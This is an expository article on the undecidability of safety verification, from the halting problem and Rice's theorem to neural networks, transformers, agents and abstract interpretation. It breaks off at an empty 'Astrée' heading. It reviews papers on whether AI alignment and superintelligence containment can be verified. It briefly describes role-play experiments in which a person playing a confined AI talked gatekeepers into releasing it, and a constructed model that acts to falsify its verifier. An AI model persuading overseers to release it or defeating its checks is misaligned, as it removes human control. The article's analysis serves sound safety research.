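# Practical Responses to Undecidability in AI Safety Verification

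## Undecidability and the choice it forces on a verifier

Safety verification is the attempt to establish, by proof or exhaustive calculation, that a system never does something its designers have ruled out. The system may be a flight computer, a reactor protection system or a neural network that steers a vehicle. Unlike testing, verification aims to cover every case, including those nobody has tried. A program that does this automatically is called a verifier.

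A yes-or-no question about a class of systems is *undecidable* when no algorithm can answer it correctly, in finite time, for every member of the class. For programs in any ordinary programming language, nearly every question about behaviour is undecidable, including whether a program is safe. Some writers claim that the alignment of AI systems is undecidable too. Whether they are right depends on whether this result applies to learned systems.

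Engineers still obtain guarantees about software by aiming for something weaker than what the theorem rules out. They prove safety for a superset of a system's possible behaviours, check the system up to a stated limit, monitor it while it runs, or restrict it enough to make analysis possible.

### The halting problem

A program halts when it stops running, as one that prints a single word and exits does. A program never halts if it gets stuck in a loop whose exit condition never comes true. The halting problem is to decide, given the text of any program and an input for it, whether the program will eventually stop on that input. Running the program does not solve the problem. If the program stops, the answer is yes, but if it is still running after a year, it might stop later or run forever.

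Alan Turing's paper of 1937 established the impossibility in substance, for closely related questions; the name came from Martin Davis in the 1950s. The shortest version of the proof is Christopher Strachey's. Suppose that somebody has written a function `halts` that reads the text of a program, always finishes, and always returns the right answer. Now write a program D that calls `halts` on D's own text and then does the opposite: if the answer is "halts", D enters an endless loop, and if the answer is "does not halt", D stops. Whichever answer `halts` returns for D is wrong. The only assumption was that `halts` exists, so it does not. (A full proof also has to show that a program can get hold of its own text, which is a standard construction.)

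### From halting to safety

Deciding whether a program is safe is, in general, no easier than deciding whether it halts. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. The theorem states that every semantic property of programs is undecidable unless it is trivial, meaning that all programs have it or none do. A semantic property concerns what a program does, as opposed to how its text is written. Whether a program returns zero on every input is semantic, while whether its text contains an "if" statement can be checked by searching the text.

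For safety the argument takes a few lines. Kalhauge, in *Introduction*, the opening lecture of a university course on program analysis, illustrates it with a program that first calls something that may run forever and then fires nuclear missiles. To turn this into a proof, take any program A and any input i, and write a new program T that does two things in order:

1. run A on i, with A cut off from the outside world so that it can do no harm of its own;
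2. fire the missiles.

T is unsafe exactly when A halts on i. A perfect safety verifier could therefore determine whether A halts on i by reading the text of T, without running it. Since A and i were arbitrary, the verifier would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

Nothing here turns on missiles. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland make the same point about a perfect checker for array bounds, a tool that would establish that a program never reads past the end of a list. Rice's general proof puts in place of the second step any program B that has the property in question, where a program that never halts lacks it. T then behaves like B if A halts, and like an endless loop if A does not. (If the endless loop has the property and B lacks it, the same argument runs on the negation.)

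Undecidability also affects programs that always finish. Notes from Georgia Tech contain an example of such a program. It sets x to 0, picks a random whole number r, runs a given machine for r steps, and sets x to 1 if the machine has stopped by then. Because r has no upper limit, x stays at 0 on every run only if the machine never halts, so no algorithm can decide in general whether x is constant.

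The difficulty is also asymmetric. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and any violation occurs after finitely many steps. Trying every input in turn, for longer and longer runs, will therefore eventually catch any unsafe program. On a safe program, the same search runs forever without a verdict. People want confirmation that a program is safe, but no general method can provide it for every safe program.

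### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem is about classes of programs and has no bearing on whether somebody can establish the safety of one particular program. If one verifier always returns "safe" and another always returns "unsafe", one of them is correct about any given program. We still don't know which one, but "no algorithm gives the right answer" cannot be true of a single program.

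In practice, tools can often determine whether a single program terminates. Bertrand Meyer argues in Communications of the ACM that undecidability does not make these termination analysers impossible. They give trustworthy answers for very large classes of programs, particularly when the programmer names a quantity that shrinks on each pass through a loop. The T2 Temporal Prover, for example, could show automatically that certain routines in Windows device drivers always return.

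A small result by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, makes precise the difference between verifying a whole class of programs and verifying a single one. Suppose a trustworthy verifier fails to prove that program Q has a property b, although Q does have it. We can add a line to the verifier that returns "true" if the text is exactly Q and the property is exactly b. The amended verifier is still trustworthy and proves strictly more than before. So for any program that has a property, some trustworthy verifier can prove it. There is no best verifier, however, because there is always another missed program to add. Whoever writes the extra line must also already know that Q has the property.

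For one fixed program, then, two threats remain. One is unprovability. Suppose a formal proof system never proves a falsehood and a computer can check its proofs. If the system could prove that each program that runs forever does so, an algorithm could solve the halting problem by alternating between running a program and searching for a proof that it never halts. One of the two would always succeed. Since no algorithm can solve the halting problem, some programs run forever without the system being able to prove it. By the same argument, some programs are safe without the system being able to prove it. A stronger system may prove a given one of these cases, but there will be others it can't prove.

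The second threat is that a proof may exist but be too long to write down, or too hard to find before the system has to ship. In most engineering, this is the threat that causes problems in practice.

### The objection that real computers are finite

The halting problem is undecidable for machines with unlimited memory, but every actual computer has a fixed number of bits and so a finite number of configurations. A deterministic machine that runs without outside interference must either stop or return to an earlier configuration, after which it repeats itself forever. A verifier can decide whether the machine halts by running it until one of these happens, and whether it is safe by checking for unsafe configurations among those it visits. If inputs arrive from outside, the verifier must follow every possible input at every step, which adds cases but keeps their number finite. On this view,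 all such questions about real computers are decidable, and the undecidability theorem matters only for idealized machines.

The objection is mathematically correct, but its practical value depends on the number of possible configurations, and n bits have 2 to the power n. A single 64-bit number has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, and a computer checking a billion of them every second would need about 584 years. Five such numbers have about 2 × 10⁹⁶ combinations, far more than the usual estimate of 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. For a million bits (125 kilobytes, less than one phone photo), the number of configurations is 301,030 digits long. Marvin Minsky analyzed the million-bit case in the 1960s and suspected that arguments based merely on finiteness carry little significance.

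There are too many configurations to check one at a time, so practical tools for finite systems reason about enormous sets of them together. The objection is therefore partly right, because verifying a finite system is possible in principle but takes a great deal of computation, which ingenious methods can sometimes reduce. That still doesn't provide a perfect verifier. In *Abstract Interpretation Based Formal Methods and Future Challenges*, Cousot treats undecidability and complexity as a single practical problem that tools always handle with some form of approximation, and he regards the tools as quite similar apart from the approximations they use.

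### Four incompatible demands

The theorem rules out a verifier that meets all of these demands together:

1. it accepts any program;
2. it covers runs of any length, on inputs of any size;
3. it always returns a correct yes or no;
4. it does so before the program runs.

Give up any one of them and the two-step program T, which first runs A and then fires, stops being an obstacle.

Suppose the verifier may refuse some programs. Under *restriction*, it accepts only programs of a limited form, so it can reject T without considering what the arbitrary program A inside it does. Jones and Nielson (1994), in *Abstract Interpretation*, give loop-free programs and Pascal's type checking as examples. Programmers of hard real-time systems, where a late answer counts as a failure, use restricted styles such as the SPARK language for the same reason. The verifier then also refuses safe programs that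 have the wrong form, and Jones and Nielson concede that many interesting problems will not fit any of the convenient forms.

*Bounded checking* accepts any program but limits the question asked about it. We can find out whether T fires within its first million steps by running it for a million steps, cut off from the launcher. If it doesn't fire, it could still do so on the next step. Cousot and colleagues give a similar example of a decidable question, whether a program halts on input 0 within n steps, and the question stays decidable for any finite set of inputs. Rice's theorem does not apply because it covers only properties that depend solely on which outputs a program computes from which inputs, and two programs that match in this respect can take different numbers of steps. The bound has to cover inputs as well as time, as the Georgia Tech construction shows.

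A verifier that may sometimes answer "unknown" can accept every program and cover every run. The usual way to build one is *over-approximation*: the verifier computes a set that contains every behaviour the system can show, and possibly others that it cannot. If nothing in the set is unsafe, the system is safe. If something in the set is unsafe, the verifier returns "unknown", because the system may or may not be able to show that behaviour. Given T, a crude verifier of this kind assumes that A might halt and that the firing command might then execute, so it returns "unknown" almost at once. It avoids error without solving the halting problem. Jones and Nielson describe this approach as accepting approximate but correct information, and compare it to numerical analysis, where an engineer who cannot solve an equation exactly accepts a value with a guaranteed margin of error.

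The remaining demand is that the verdict come in advance. Without it, one can place a *runtime monitor*, a program that watches a running system and reports or prevents violations, between T and the launcher. If A halts, the monitor blocks the firing command, and if A never halts, no command arrives. Nobody has to predict which will happen. Unlike a verifier's verdict, the monitor's result covers only the current run up to the present moment, and it is useful only if the harm is still avoidable when the warning comes.

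The word "algorithm" also implies that no person helps. Jones and Nielson list interactive help as a separate way out but doubt its value, since users often cannot draw useful conclusions from the mass of obscure facts a machine presents to them. Course notes from the University of Oregon are more favourable. According to the notes, human-assisted proving avoids undecidability by giving up automation. It requires considerable skilled labour, but sometimes achieves everything one could want of a verifier, up to the limits of the proof tool. These judgements can both be true, because the labour goes into finding the proof, and the machine can check a finished proof mechanically. In terms of the four demands, a person working with a proof checker is another verifier that sometimes has no answer, because the person may not find a proof.

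A tool can also do worse than answer "unknown". The Maryland slides list analysers that never finish, which tool builders tend to avoid because users find them confusing, and analysers that miss errors. Ordinary testing can miss errors too. Møller and Schwartzbach (2024), in *Static Program Analysis*, repeat the well-known observation that testing may reveal errors but cannot show that there are none.

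### Sound, complete and false alarm

A *sound* verifier never calls an unsafe system safe. A *complete* verifier, given enough time, proves the safety of every safe system in its class. A *false alarm* is a report of possible danger in a safe system.

Cousot and colleagues give the definitions in symbols. A verifier V takes a program P and a property a, always finishes, and returns either "true" or "don't know". Then:

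- V is sound if, for every P and a, V(P, a) = true implies that P has property a;
- V is complete if, for every P and a, P having property a implies that V(P, a) = true.

Under their version of Rice's theorem, a verifier for semantic properties can be both sound and complete only if every property it handles is trivial. Removing the verifier's time limit does not avoid this problem for safety. If a sound procedure could eventually confirm every safe program, running it alongside the search for violations described earlier would decide every case, which the theorem rules out.

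A verifier that returns "don't know" for every program is sound but useless. Meyer compares it to a bank that declines every card payment, which prevents fraud but also stops customers from buying anything. A bank that approves every payment is like a complete verifier, because it never refuses an honest customer. To judge a sound verifier, we therefore also need to know how often it gives a definite answer.

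When a verifier can't be both sound and complete, Meyer would generally give up completeness, because a false alarm does less damage than a missed error. He qualifies this heavily because, in his experience, "false alarms kill an analyzer". People are delighted with a tool the first time they run it, but they stop using it when they find only a few useful warnings among many irrelevant ones. He proposes to measure precision as the share of reported violations that are real. If a tool issues 100 warnings and 5 concern real faults, its precision is 0.05, and a programmer has to investigate twenty warnings on average to find one fault. Even a perfectly sound tool may therefore fail to make anyone safer. Meyer also allows that tools are often not fully sound in practice, because builders add support for a programming language piece by piece, and the guarantee doesn't cover features they have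 not yet handled.

"Sound" and "complete" depend on which statement the tool is supposed to get right, and the two terms switch places when that statement is negated. Meyer gives the example of an analysis that wrongly classifies some reachable code as dead (unreachable). In a style checker that warns about dead code, this mistake is a false alarm, which is a failure of completeness. In a compiler that deletes dead code, the same mistake removes needed code, which is a failure of soundness. Kalhauge states that a sound analysis that rejects faulty programs is the same thing as a complete analysis that finds faults.

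Some of the literature on bug finding uses the words the other way round. According to the abstract of a talk at SPLASH (2016), a conference on programming and software, a sound *dynamic* analysis, which runs the program, typically warns only of true bugs, whereas a sound *static* analysis, which examines the program's text, catches all bugs. A dynamic tool can therefore be sound in this sense and still miss a fatal fault. Anyone who relies on a "sound" tool for safety should check whether the guarantee applies to its warnings or to the absence of warnings.

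### A running example

A system small enough to write on one line can serve to compare the four responses. Its state is a single number x, which might stand for how far a machine has drifted from its proper position. At each step a controller chooses a correction u, and the next state is

x_next = 1.5x − u.

With no correction, any drift grows by half at every step. The controller is a neural network with two units:

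u = g(ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)),

where ReLU(z), short for "rectified linear unit" and a very common building block of neural networks, is the larger of z and 0. The number g is a weight of the sort that training would normally set. At x = 1, for instance, the two units output 1 and 0, so u equals g and the next state is 1.5 − g.

The system runs in an endless loop. It starts with x anywhere from 0 to 1 and is unsafe when x exceeds 2. In the version with g = 0.4, it eventually becomes unsafe, and in the version with g = 0.6, it stays safe forever. Both versions are simple enough to solve by hand, so we can check each method's verdict against the correct answer.

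## Whether the undecidability results apply to learned systems

### The argument that nobody can verify a superintelligence

In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues published *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, which argues that no procedure can guarantee that a superintelligent AI does no harm. Many popular summaries presented it as a refutation of safe AI in general. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), a reply from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reconstructs the argument roughly like this:

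1. To guarantee that an AI system is safe, we need a procedure that determines from its code whether it will ever do something unsafe.
2. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can do this for every program.
3. A superintelligence is general enough to run any program as a subroutine, and nobody can predict which ones it will run.
4. Guaranteeing its safety would therefore mean guaranteeing the safety of arbitrary programs, which is impossible.

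The claim about Rice's theorem depends on the same reduction, in which the program T runs A and then fires the missiles. To apply the theorem, Alfonseca and colleagues need safety to depend only on outputs. They call a machine contained if it never produces an output that harms humans, and they assume that a precise definition of "harm" already exists.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about *inner alignment*, the question of whether a model implements the objective its designers specified. The paper makes the generous assumption that somebody has captured human values in a computable "judge" function, which takes an input and an output and returns true or false. A model is aligned if the judge returns true for its output on every input. The proof is the same as Strachey's, with "aligned" in place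 of "halts". If a verifier worked for every model, somebody could build a model that runs the verifier on its own code and then behaves in a way that makes the verdict false. Even a perfect specification of human values would therefore not make alignment decidable for arbitrary models.

Melo and colleagues stress that their theorem is about arbitrary models. They think developers can still build models from parts already proven aligned, and should do so.

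### Does Rice's theorem cover safety?

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that Alfonseca and colleagues misapply Rice's theorem, because it covers only traits that depend solely on a machine's inputs and outputs, while containment also depends on how the machine computes them. Given a contained machine M, one can build a machine N that writes a secret into its memory, erases it, and then behaves exactly like M. N's outputs are identical to M's, but N isn't contained, because anyone watching its memory learns the secret.

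Fox also argues that a program that habitually deliberates too long in urgent cases isn't moral, however good its eventual answers. In his example, an autonomous bus with twenty schoolchildren aboard has less than a second to choose between driving off a bluff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car. He conjectures that being intelligent and being moral both involve a time limit. If so, Rice's theorem can't establish that either is undecidable, because a slow program and a fast one can compute the same function.

 

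Fox is right about the theorem, but undecidability can still follow directly from the halting problem. With a small change to the Georgia Tech construction, the program takes a row of r strokes as input, runs A in isolation for r steps, and does harm if A has halted by then. It finishes in time roughly proportional to the length of its input, and it is harmless on every input exactly when A never halts. So no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it is both fast and harmless. Fox's condition about leaks from memory doesn't avoid this result, provided the program can simulate A without writing down anything secret.

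Fox proves that some traits outside the scope of Rice's theorem are undecidable, and he expects containment to be one of them. His evidence for containment is weaker than the reduction. He cites role-playing experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, playing an AI confined to a chat window, persuaded human gatekeepers to release him in three of five attempts. The experiments show that gatekeepers can be persuaded, which has little bearing on whether an algorithm can decide containment.

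### The premise about arbitrary programs

CSER replies that the theorem concerns programs in general, not the particular system someone wants to deploy. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply, which is why they assume that a superintelligence may run arbitrary subroutines. CSER answers that developers could build an AI that doesn't. It also doubts that a system running arbitrary programs should be called superintelligent, since a capable system would choose programs that are likely to finish and to help with the task. A person with paper, pencil and rubber can also execute any program, but we don't generally consider people unpredictable in principle.

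The argument depends mostly on the premise about subroutines, which supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to, even if it is true. Suppose that a system U has access to the missile launcher and runs any program a user supplies. No algorithm can determine, for every request, whether U will fire. But it is easy to determine that U is not safe on all requests, because a user can supply a program that fires the launcher. If U has no access to the launcher or to anything else that could cause harm, it is safe whatever it runs. The hard cases are systems that must correctly decide which programs to run and which to refuse.

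CSER's reply is also weaker when applied to learned systems. It relies on engineers writing programs they can reason about, and CSER claims that a program is unpredictable in principle only if it is made unpredictable on purpose. But training sets a neural network's weights, rather than a person writing them by hand, and it doesn't select for weights that people can analyse.

The reply is better framed in terms of the architecture: can one algorithm decide safety for every network with a given architecture? If these networks can imitate arbitrary programs, the halting problem carries over. If they can't, safety may be decidable even if the weights are opaque.

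### Newer impossibility claims

Three more recent papers try to extend the impossibility result. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may abstain, and trusted if people assume it is safe. They call it an AGI if it can solve, with non-zero probability, every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

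In the simplest case, system A always answers whether a given program terminates. Strachey's program D, which is built around A, loops forever if A answers that D terminates and stops otherwise. If A is safe, it can't answer that D terminates, because D would then loop forever, so D stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this proof, but A can never give the correct answer, so A isn't an AGI under the definition.

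The proof is sound, but it concerns what a safe system can do and does not show whether we can verify that a system is safe. Its definition of AGI is also very demanding, since one contrived program is enough for a system to fail it. Panigrahy and Sharan say that looser definitions may still be useful and may avoid the conflict.

The other two papers are preprints from 2026 that have not been peer reviewed. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast all at once, where "fast" means that its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the system. Part of the argument applies known results about neural networks and Turing-complete systems. The other part is a statistical argument that a fast verifier can test only finitely many inputs, and an aligned system and a misaligned one may give the same outputs on all of them.

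Agarwal illustrates this with a classifier that outputs 1 when a number x between 0 and 1 exceeds a threshold θ, and that counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values, so a verifier that tests no input there can't distinguish them. A sound verifier that tests only 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 must reject every aligned classifier with a positive threshold.

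The statistical argument limits testing from the outside, but it doesn't cover verifiers that read the weights, as most neural network verifiers do. Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, and a procedure that can read θ only has to compare it with 0.05.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, goes further and claims that restricting attention to finite hardware doesn't avoid undecidability. He relies on Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary logical statement holds in every finite structure. He grants that exhaustive search can decide safety for any fixed finite system. The undecidability appears only when the guarantee has to cover finite configurations of every size. A manufacturer who certifies one configuration,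 or every configuration up to a stated size, doesn't need a guarantee that broad.

Gumbau Mezquita replies that a self-modifying system may turn into any of these configurations. He models self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor, and proves that, for certain rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its successor has the same safety status. He concludes from this that no algorithm can determine whether the next version of a system will be safe, even if we know the current one is, and that we can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

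Neither conclusion follows. In his example, "safe" means that a program answers every input, and the modification makes the program answer only input 0. After one modification no program is safe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is right every time. The undecidability comes from programs whose current safety is unknown. A program that adds 2 to all its answers at each modification never stops changing, but it will obviously go on answering every input. His theorem does rule out a test that works for every program under such a rule.

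### Feedforward networks

A feedforward network passes its input through a fixed number of layers and then stops. The usual verification question is whether any input in a given region produces an output that violates a stated condition, such as a limit on the steering angle.

For networks built from ReLU units, an algorithm can always determine whether any input violates a linear condition. Each unit either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. Once we fix which of the two each unit does, the whole network is a linear function, and standard methods can quickly find a violating input or show that there is none. A network with n units has at most 2ⁿ such patterns, so a verifier can in principle check them all. The controller in the running example has two units and therefore at most four patterns, but a network with 300 units can have up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰, too many to check one by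 one.

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a "yes" answer given the right evidence, which here is an input that breaks the rule. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm solves them quickly in every case. Solvers can still do well on particular networks, because the result concerns the worst case.

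It isn't known whether verification is decidable for networks that compute with exact real numbers and use smooth units, such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Because of the exponential function, these networks don't break up into linear pieces. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac et al., 2023) proves that the question is equivalent to an open problem posed by Alfred Tarski. Tarski had found an algorithm that decides every statement about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparison, and he asked whether an algorithm could also decide statements that include the exponential function. Macintyre and Wilkie later showed that one can if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved claim in number theory, is true. On a physical computer, which stores each number in a fixed number of bits, the verification problem is finite and therefore decidable.

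### Recurrent networks and feedback loops

A recurrent network carries a state from one step to the next and can run for any number of steps. Siegelmann and Sontag showed in the 1990s that such a network can simulate any Turing machine if it calculates with exact fractions. It stores the machine's memory in the digits of a fraction, and a few units can read, delete or add a digit using only multiplication, addition and clipping. Whether such a network ever reaches an unsafe state is therefore undecidable.

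A feedforward controller in a feedback loop with its surroundings behaves like a recurrent network, because each correction changes the state, and the new state is the next input. With exact arithmetic and enough state variables, no algorithm can decide for every ReLU controller whether the loop stays safe forever, even though a single pass through the network is easy to analyse in principle.

The running example is an easy member of this class. When x is positive, each step multiplies it by 1.5 − g, so for g between 0 and 1.5, the system is safe exactly when g is at least 0.5.

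Fixed precision makes the general problem decidable again. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) note in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* that a recurrent network whose state consists of D numbers of k bits each is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states, in this case 2^(kD) of them. A verifier can search these states for an unsafe one, but with a thousand 16-bit numbers the number of states has 4,817 digits, which is too many to check one by one.

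### Transformers that read an input

Most large language models today are transformers, networks that process a sequence of symbols using *attention*. At each position, attention scores the other positions and weights the information from them by those scores. Most deployed models use softmax attention, which gives every visible position some weight. Theorists often study hard attention, where only the highest-scoring positions count, because it is easier to analyse.

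*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether a given encoder, a transformer that reads a whole input and then accepts or rejects it, accepts at least one input. Many safety questions have this form. For example, if a protocol requires every key in a message to be followed immediately by a value, we can ask whether the encoder accepts any message that breaks this rule.

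The problem is undecidable for an idealised class of encoders with hard attention. The proof uses a tiling puzzle with rules for which tiles may sit side by side and which may sit above one another. The task is to build a triangle with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on, starting and ending with specified tiles. Each row can represent the memory of a Turing machine at one moment, so no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary puzzle has a solution.

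The authors build an encoder that checks proposed solutions, written out row by row as a string of symbols:

1. The first two layers calculate each tile's row and column from its position in the string.
2. The third layer compares each tile with its neighbours, including the one in the same column of the next row, and checks the rules.
3. The fourth layer gathers the results at the final position and accepts if every check succeeded.

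The encoder accepts some input exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Four layers are enough for this, so the difficulty doesn't depend on the size of modern models.

The undecidability result does depend on inputs of unlimited length. The problem remains undecidable even if the number of bits per value grows only logarithmically with input length, because the encoder needs little more than enough precision to track positions. Limiting precision therefore helps only if the limit stays the same as inputs get longer.

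Sälzer and colleagues show that a limit on input length makes the problem decidable for any encoder that a computer can evaluate, because only finitely many inputs remain. The complexity depends on how we write the limit. In unary, where a limit of 1,000 takes a thousand strokes, the problem is NP-complete for any class that includes the idealised encoders. In binary, where the same limit takes ten digits, it is NEXPTIME-complete. NEXPTIME-complete problems are the hardest of those whose "yes" answers a computer can check, given the right evidence, in time exponential in the length of the problem's description. The two results differ because complexity theory measures difficulty relative to the length of that description, and binary makes the description of the same problem much shorter.

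Checking every input one by one is infeasible whether or not the undecidability results apply, because a vocabulary of 50,000 symbols allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ inputs of length 1,000.

The other way to make the problem decidable is fixed-width arithmetic, where every value has the same number of bits regardless of input length. An encoder can then distinguish only a limited number of situations, so if it accepts a very long input, we can remove some stretch of that input without changing the result. A verifier therefore needs to search only inputs up to a length exponential in the size of the encoder. This argument puts the problem in NEXPTIME for both softmax and hard attention, provided the encoder represents positions by a repeating pattern.

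If the encoder may represent positions in any way, the problem is still decidable but NEXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NEXPTIME. It has been proved that no algorithm can solve all cases of a NEXPTIME-hard problem in polynomial time, which nobody has proved for NP-complete problems.

Bergsträßer and colleagues find an even higher complexity for transformers in which each position attends to exactly one other. Determining whether such a transformer accepts any input is EXPSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with memory exponential in the size of the description. Determining whether two of these transformers accept the same inputs is equally hard. Both results also hold at fixed precision. They are consistent with the NEXPTIME result because these transformers have masks, which restrict each position to attending only to earlier or only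 to later symbols, and the encoders of Sälzer and colleagues have no masks.

Masks allow a fairly small transformer to check a very large counter. The shortest input it accepts can therefore have at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ symbols (about 10⁷⁷ for n = 8), although the transformer's size grows only polynomially with n. If the transformer accepts only unsafe inputs, it is unsafe in theory, but no user will ever type an input that long. A product with a fixed limit on input length avoids this source of difficulty, though the bounded problem can still be very hard.

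The undecidability proof of Sälzer and colleagues relies on hard attention, and they left open whether it extends to softmax. According to Bergsträßer and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Sälzer and others has since shown that verification is undecidable for softmax transformers, even without position encodings, when precision is finite but has no fixed limit. Fixing the precision can make verification decidable.

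### Transformers that generate text

A language model writes one symbol at a time and reads what it has written before choosing the next, so it can compute for as long as it keeps writing. It can simulate a Turing machine by writing a log of the machine's steps and using attention to find the machine's last visit to a given memory cell. Pérez and colleagues showed in 2021 that idealised transformers of this kind are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. Jiang and colleagues extended this result to softmax attention in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025). Li and Wang showed in the same year that even fixed precision is enough if the context window, the text the model can read at once, can grow without limit.

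Deployed models have a fixed context window and fixed precision. Agarwal concedes that such models are not Turing-complete in the sense Rice's theorem requires, and that the relevant obstacle for them is computational hardness. With a vocabulary of V symbols and a window of n symbols, there are at most Vⁿ full windows, so a verifier could in principle follow every possible transition between them, even if the model never stops writing. Alignment is therefore decidable for a deployed language model taken by itself, provided that alignment is precisely defined in terms of the text the model can produce. In practice, there can be too many cases for exact verification to be feasible.

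The table summarises the results for each class. Its "decidable" column shows whether one algorithm can give the right answer for every system in the class.

| System class | Decidable? | Complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, ReLU units, linear conditions | Yes | NP-complete | Katz and colleagues |
| Feedforward, sigmoid units, exact arithmetic | Unknown | Equivalent to Tarski's open problem | Isac and colleagues |
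| Recurrent, exact fractions | No | – | Siegelmann and Sontag |
| Recurrent, D numbers of k bits | Yes | Search over up to 2^(kD) states | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
| Idealised hard-attention encoder, unlimited or logarithmic precision | No | – | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Softmax transformer, unlimited precision | No | – | Sälzer and others (2026) |
| Encoders including the idealised class, bounded input length | Yes | NP-complete (unary limit) or NEXPTIME-complete (binary limit) | Sälzer and colleagues |
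| Encoder, fixed-width arithmetic, repeating position pattern | Yes | In NEXPTIME | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Encoder, fixed-width arithmetic, any position encoding | Yes | NEXPTIME-hard | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Transformer attending to one position at a time, with masks | Yes | EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
| Text-generating transformer, unlimited context | No | – | Pérez and colleagues; Jiang and colleagues |
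| Text-generating transformer, fixed context and precision | Yes | Search over up to Vⁿ full windows | Follows from finiteness |

### Tools and external memory

Many language models now work as agents, where software calls the model repeatedly, carries out the actions it chooses and feeds back the results. A single call is guaranteed to end if the software cuts it off after a fixed number of symbols. Melo and colleagues point out that an agent can lose this guarantee. It may never stop if it runs until the model outputs a signal that the task is finished. Limiting the total number of steps restores the guarantee.

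Melo and colleagues add that once a system is certain to halt, its alignment becomes decidable, but this is true only if the number of possible inputs is also finite. The program that reads r strokes and runs A for r steps always halts, but its safety is still undecidable. An agent that reads documents of any length therefore needs a limit on its total input as well as on its steps.

External memory removes the limit set by the context window. Schuurmans showed in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023) that Flan-U-PaLM 540B, with its weights unchanged, could simulate a universal Turing machine when connected to a readable and writable memory. The model supplied the rules for each step, and the memory served as the tape. With unlimited memory, no algorithm can determine for every possible initial content of the memory whether such a system will eventually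 take an unsafe action. Real storage is finite, so the question is decidable, but only in principle.

A code interpreter has a similar effect. CSER suggested that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, but a coding agent is useful largely because it runs programs it has just written. A verifier that must approve each of these programs has to solve the original problem, since any of them could have the form of T. Even a complete analysis of the model's weights wouldn't establish what an arbitrary program does when it runs. The developer can still control what the interpreter can access.

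## Sound over-approximation

The hard part of over-approximation is building a verifier that rarely returns "unknown". Most such verifiers use *abstract interpretation*, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot published in 1977. The verifier executes the program on descriptions of sets of states instead of on one state at a time, and each description must cover every state the program could reach at that point.

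### Abstract states, sound steps and widening

An *abstract state* describes a set of ordinary, or *concrete*, states. In the simplest example, the abstract state "positive" stands for every number above zero. A positive number times a negative one is always negative, so a verifier that tracks only signs can determine the sign of the product. But a positive number plus a negative one can be positive, negative or zero, so the verifier has to represent the sum as "any number". An interval such as [2, 5], which stands for all numbers from 2 to 5, keeps more information than a sign.

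Write γ(a) for the set of concrete states that the abstract state a stands for. Let f be one step of the program and f# the verifier's version of it, which works on abstract states. The step is sound if, for every a,

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)).

The abstract result covers every state that the real step can reach from the starting set, and it may also cover states that the real step can't reach. If every step's abstract result covers all the reachable states, so does the result of any sequence of steps. The designer of a verifier can therefore check each kind of instruction once and rely on that check in every program.

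Unreachable states often enter an over-approximation where two paths merge. If one branch of an "if" leaves x in [0, 1] and the other leaves it in [5, 6], the smallest interval that covers both is [0, 6]. This interval includes 3, although no run produces that value. If the program then divides by x − 3, the verifier raises a false alarm about a possible division by zero.

Loops need something extra. Take a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 1 as long as it is below 1,000. The verifier finds [0, 0], then [0, 1], then [0, 2], and needs a thousand passes to finish. If the loop had no limit, it would never finish. The Cousots' solution is *widening*, an operation that combines the old abstract state with the new one and has two properties:

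1. the result covers both states;
2. however often the verifier repeats the operation, the result stops changing after finitely many passes.

The usual widening for intervals keeps any bound that has not changed and replaces any bound that has moved outward with ∞ or −∞. After [0, 0] and [0, 1], the verifier jumps to [0, ∞). Another pass adds no new values, so the analysis stops. The resulting set is an *inductive invariant*, meaning that it contains the starting states and no step of the program leaves it. If an inductive invariant contains no unsafe state, the program never reaches one.

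Widening often overshoots, as it did here. The verifier can recover some of the lost precision with a further pass that doesn't widen. The loop adds 1 only when the counter is below 1,000, so the counter can't exceed 1,000, and the interval shrinks to [0, 1000], which is exact. This repair doesn't always work, so although widening guarantees that the analysis ends on every program, the final set for some safe programs is too large to prove them safe.

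### Astrée

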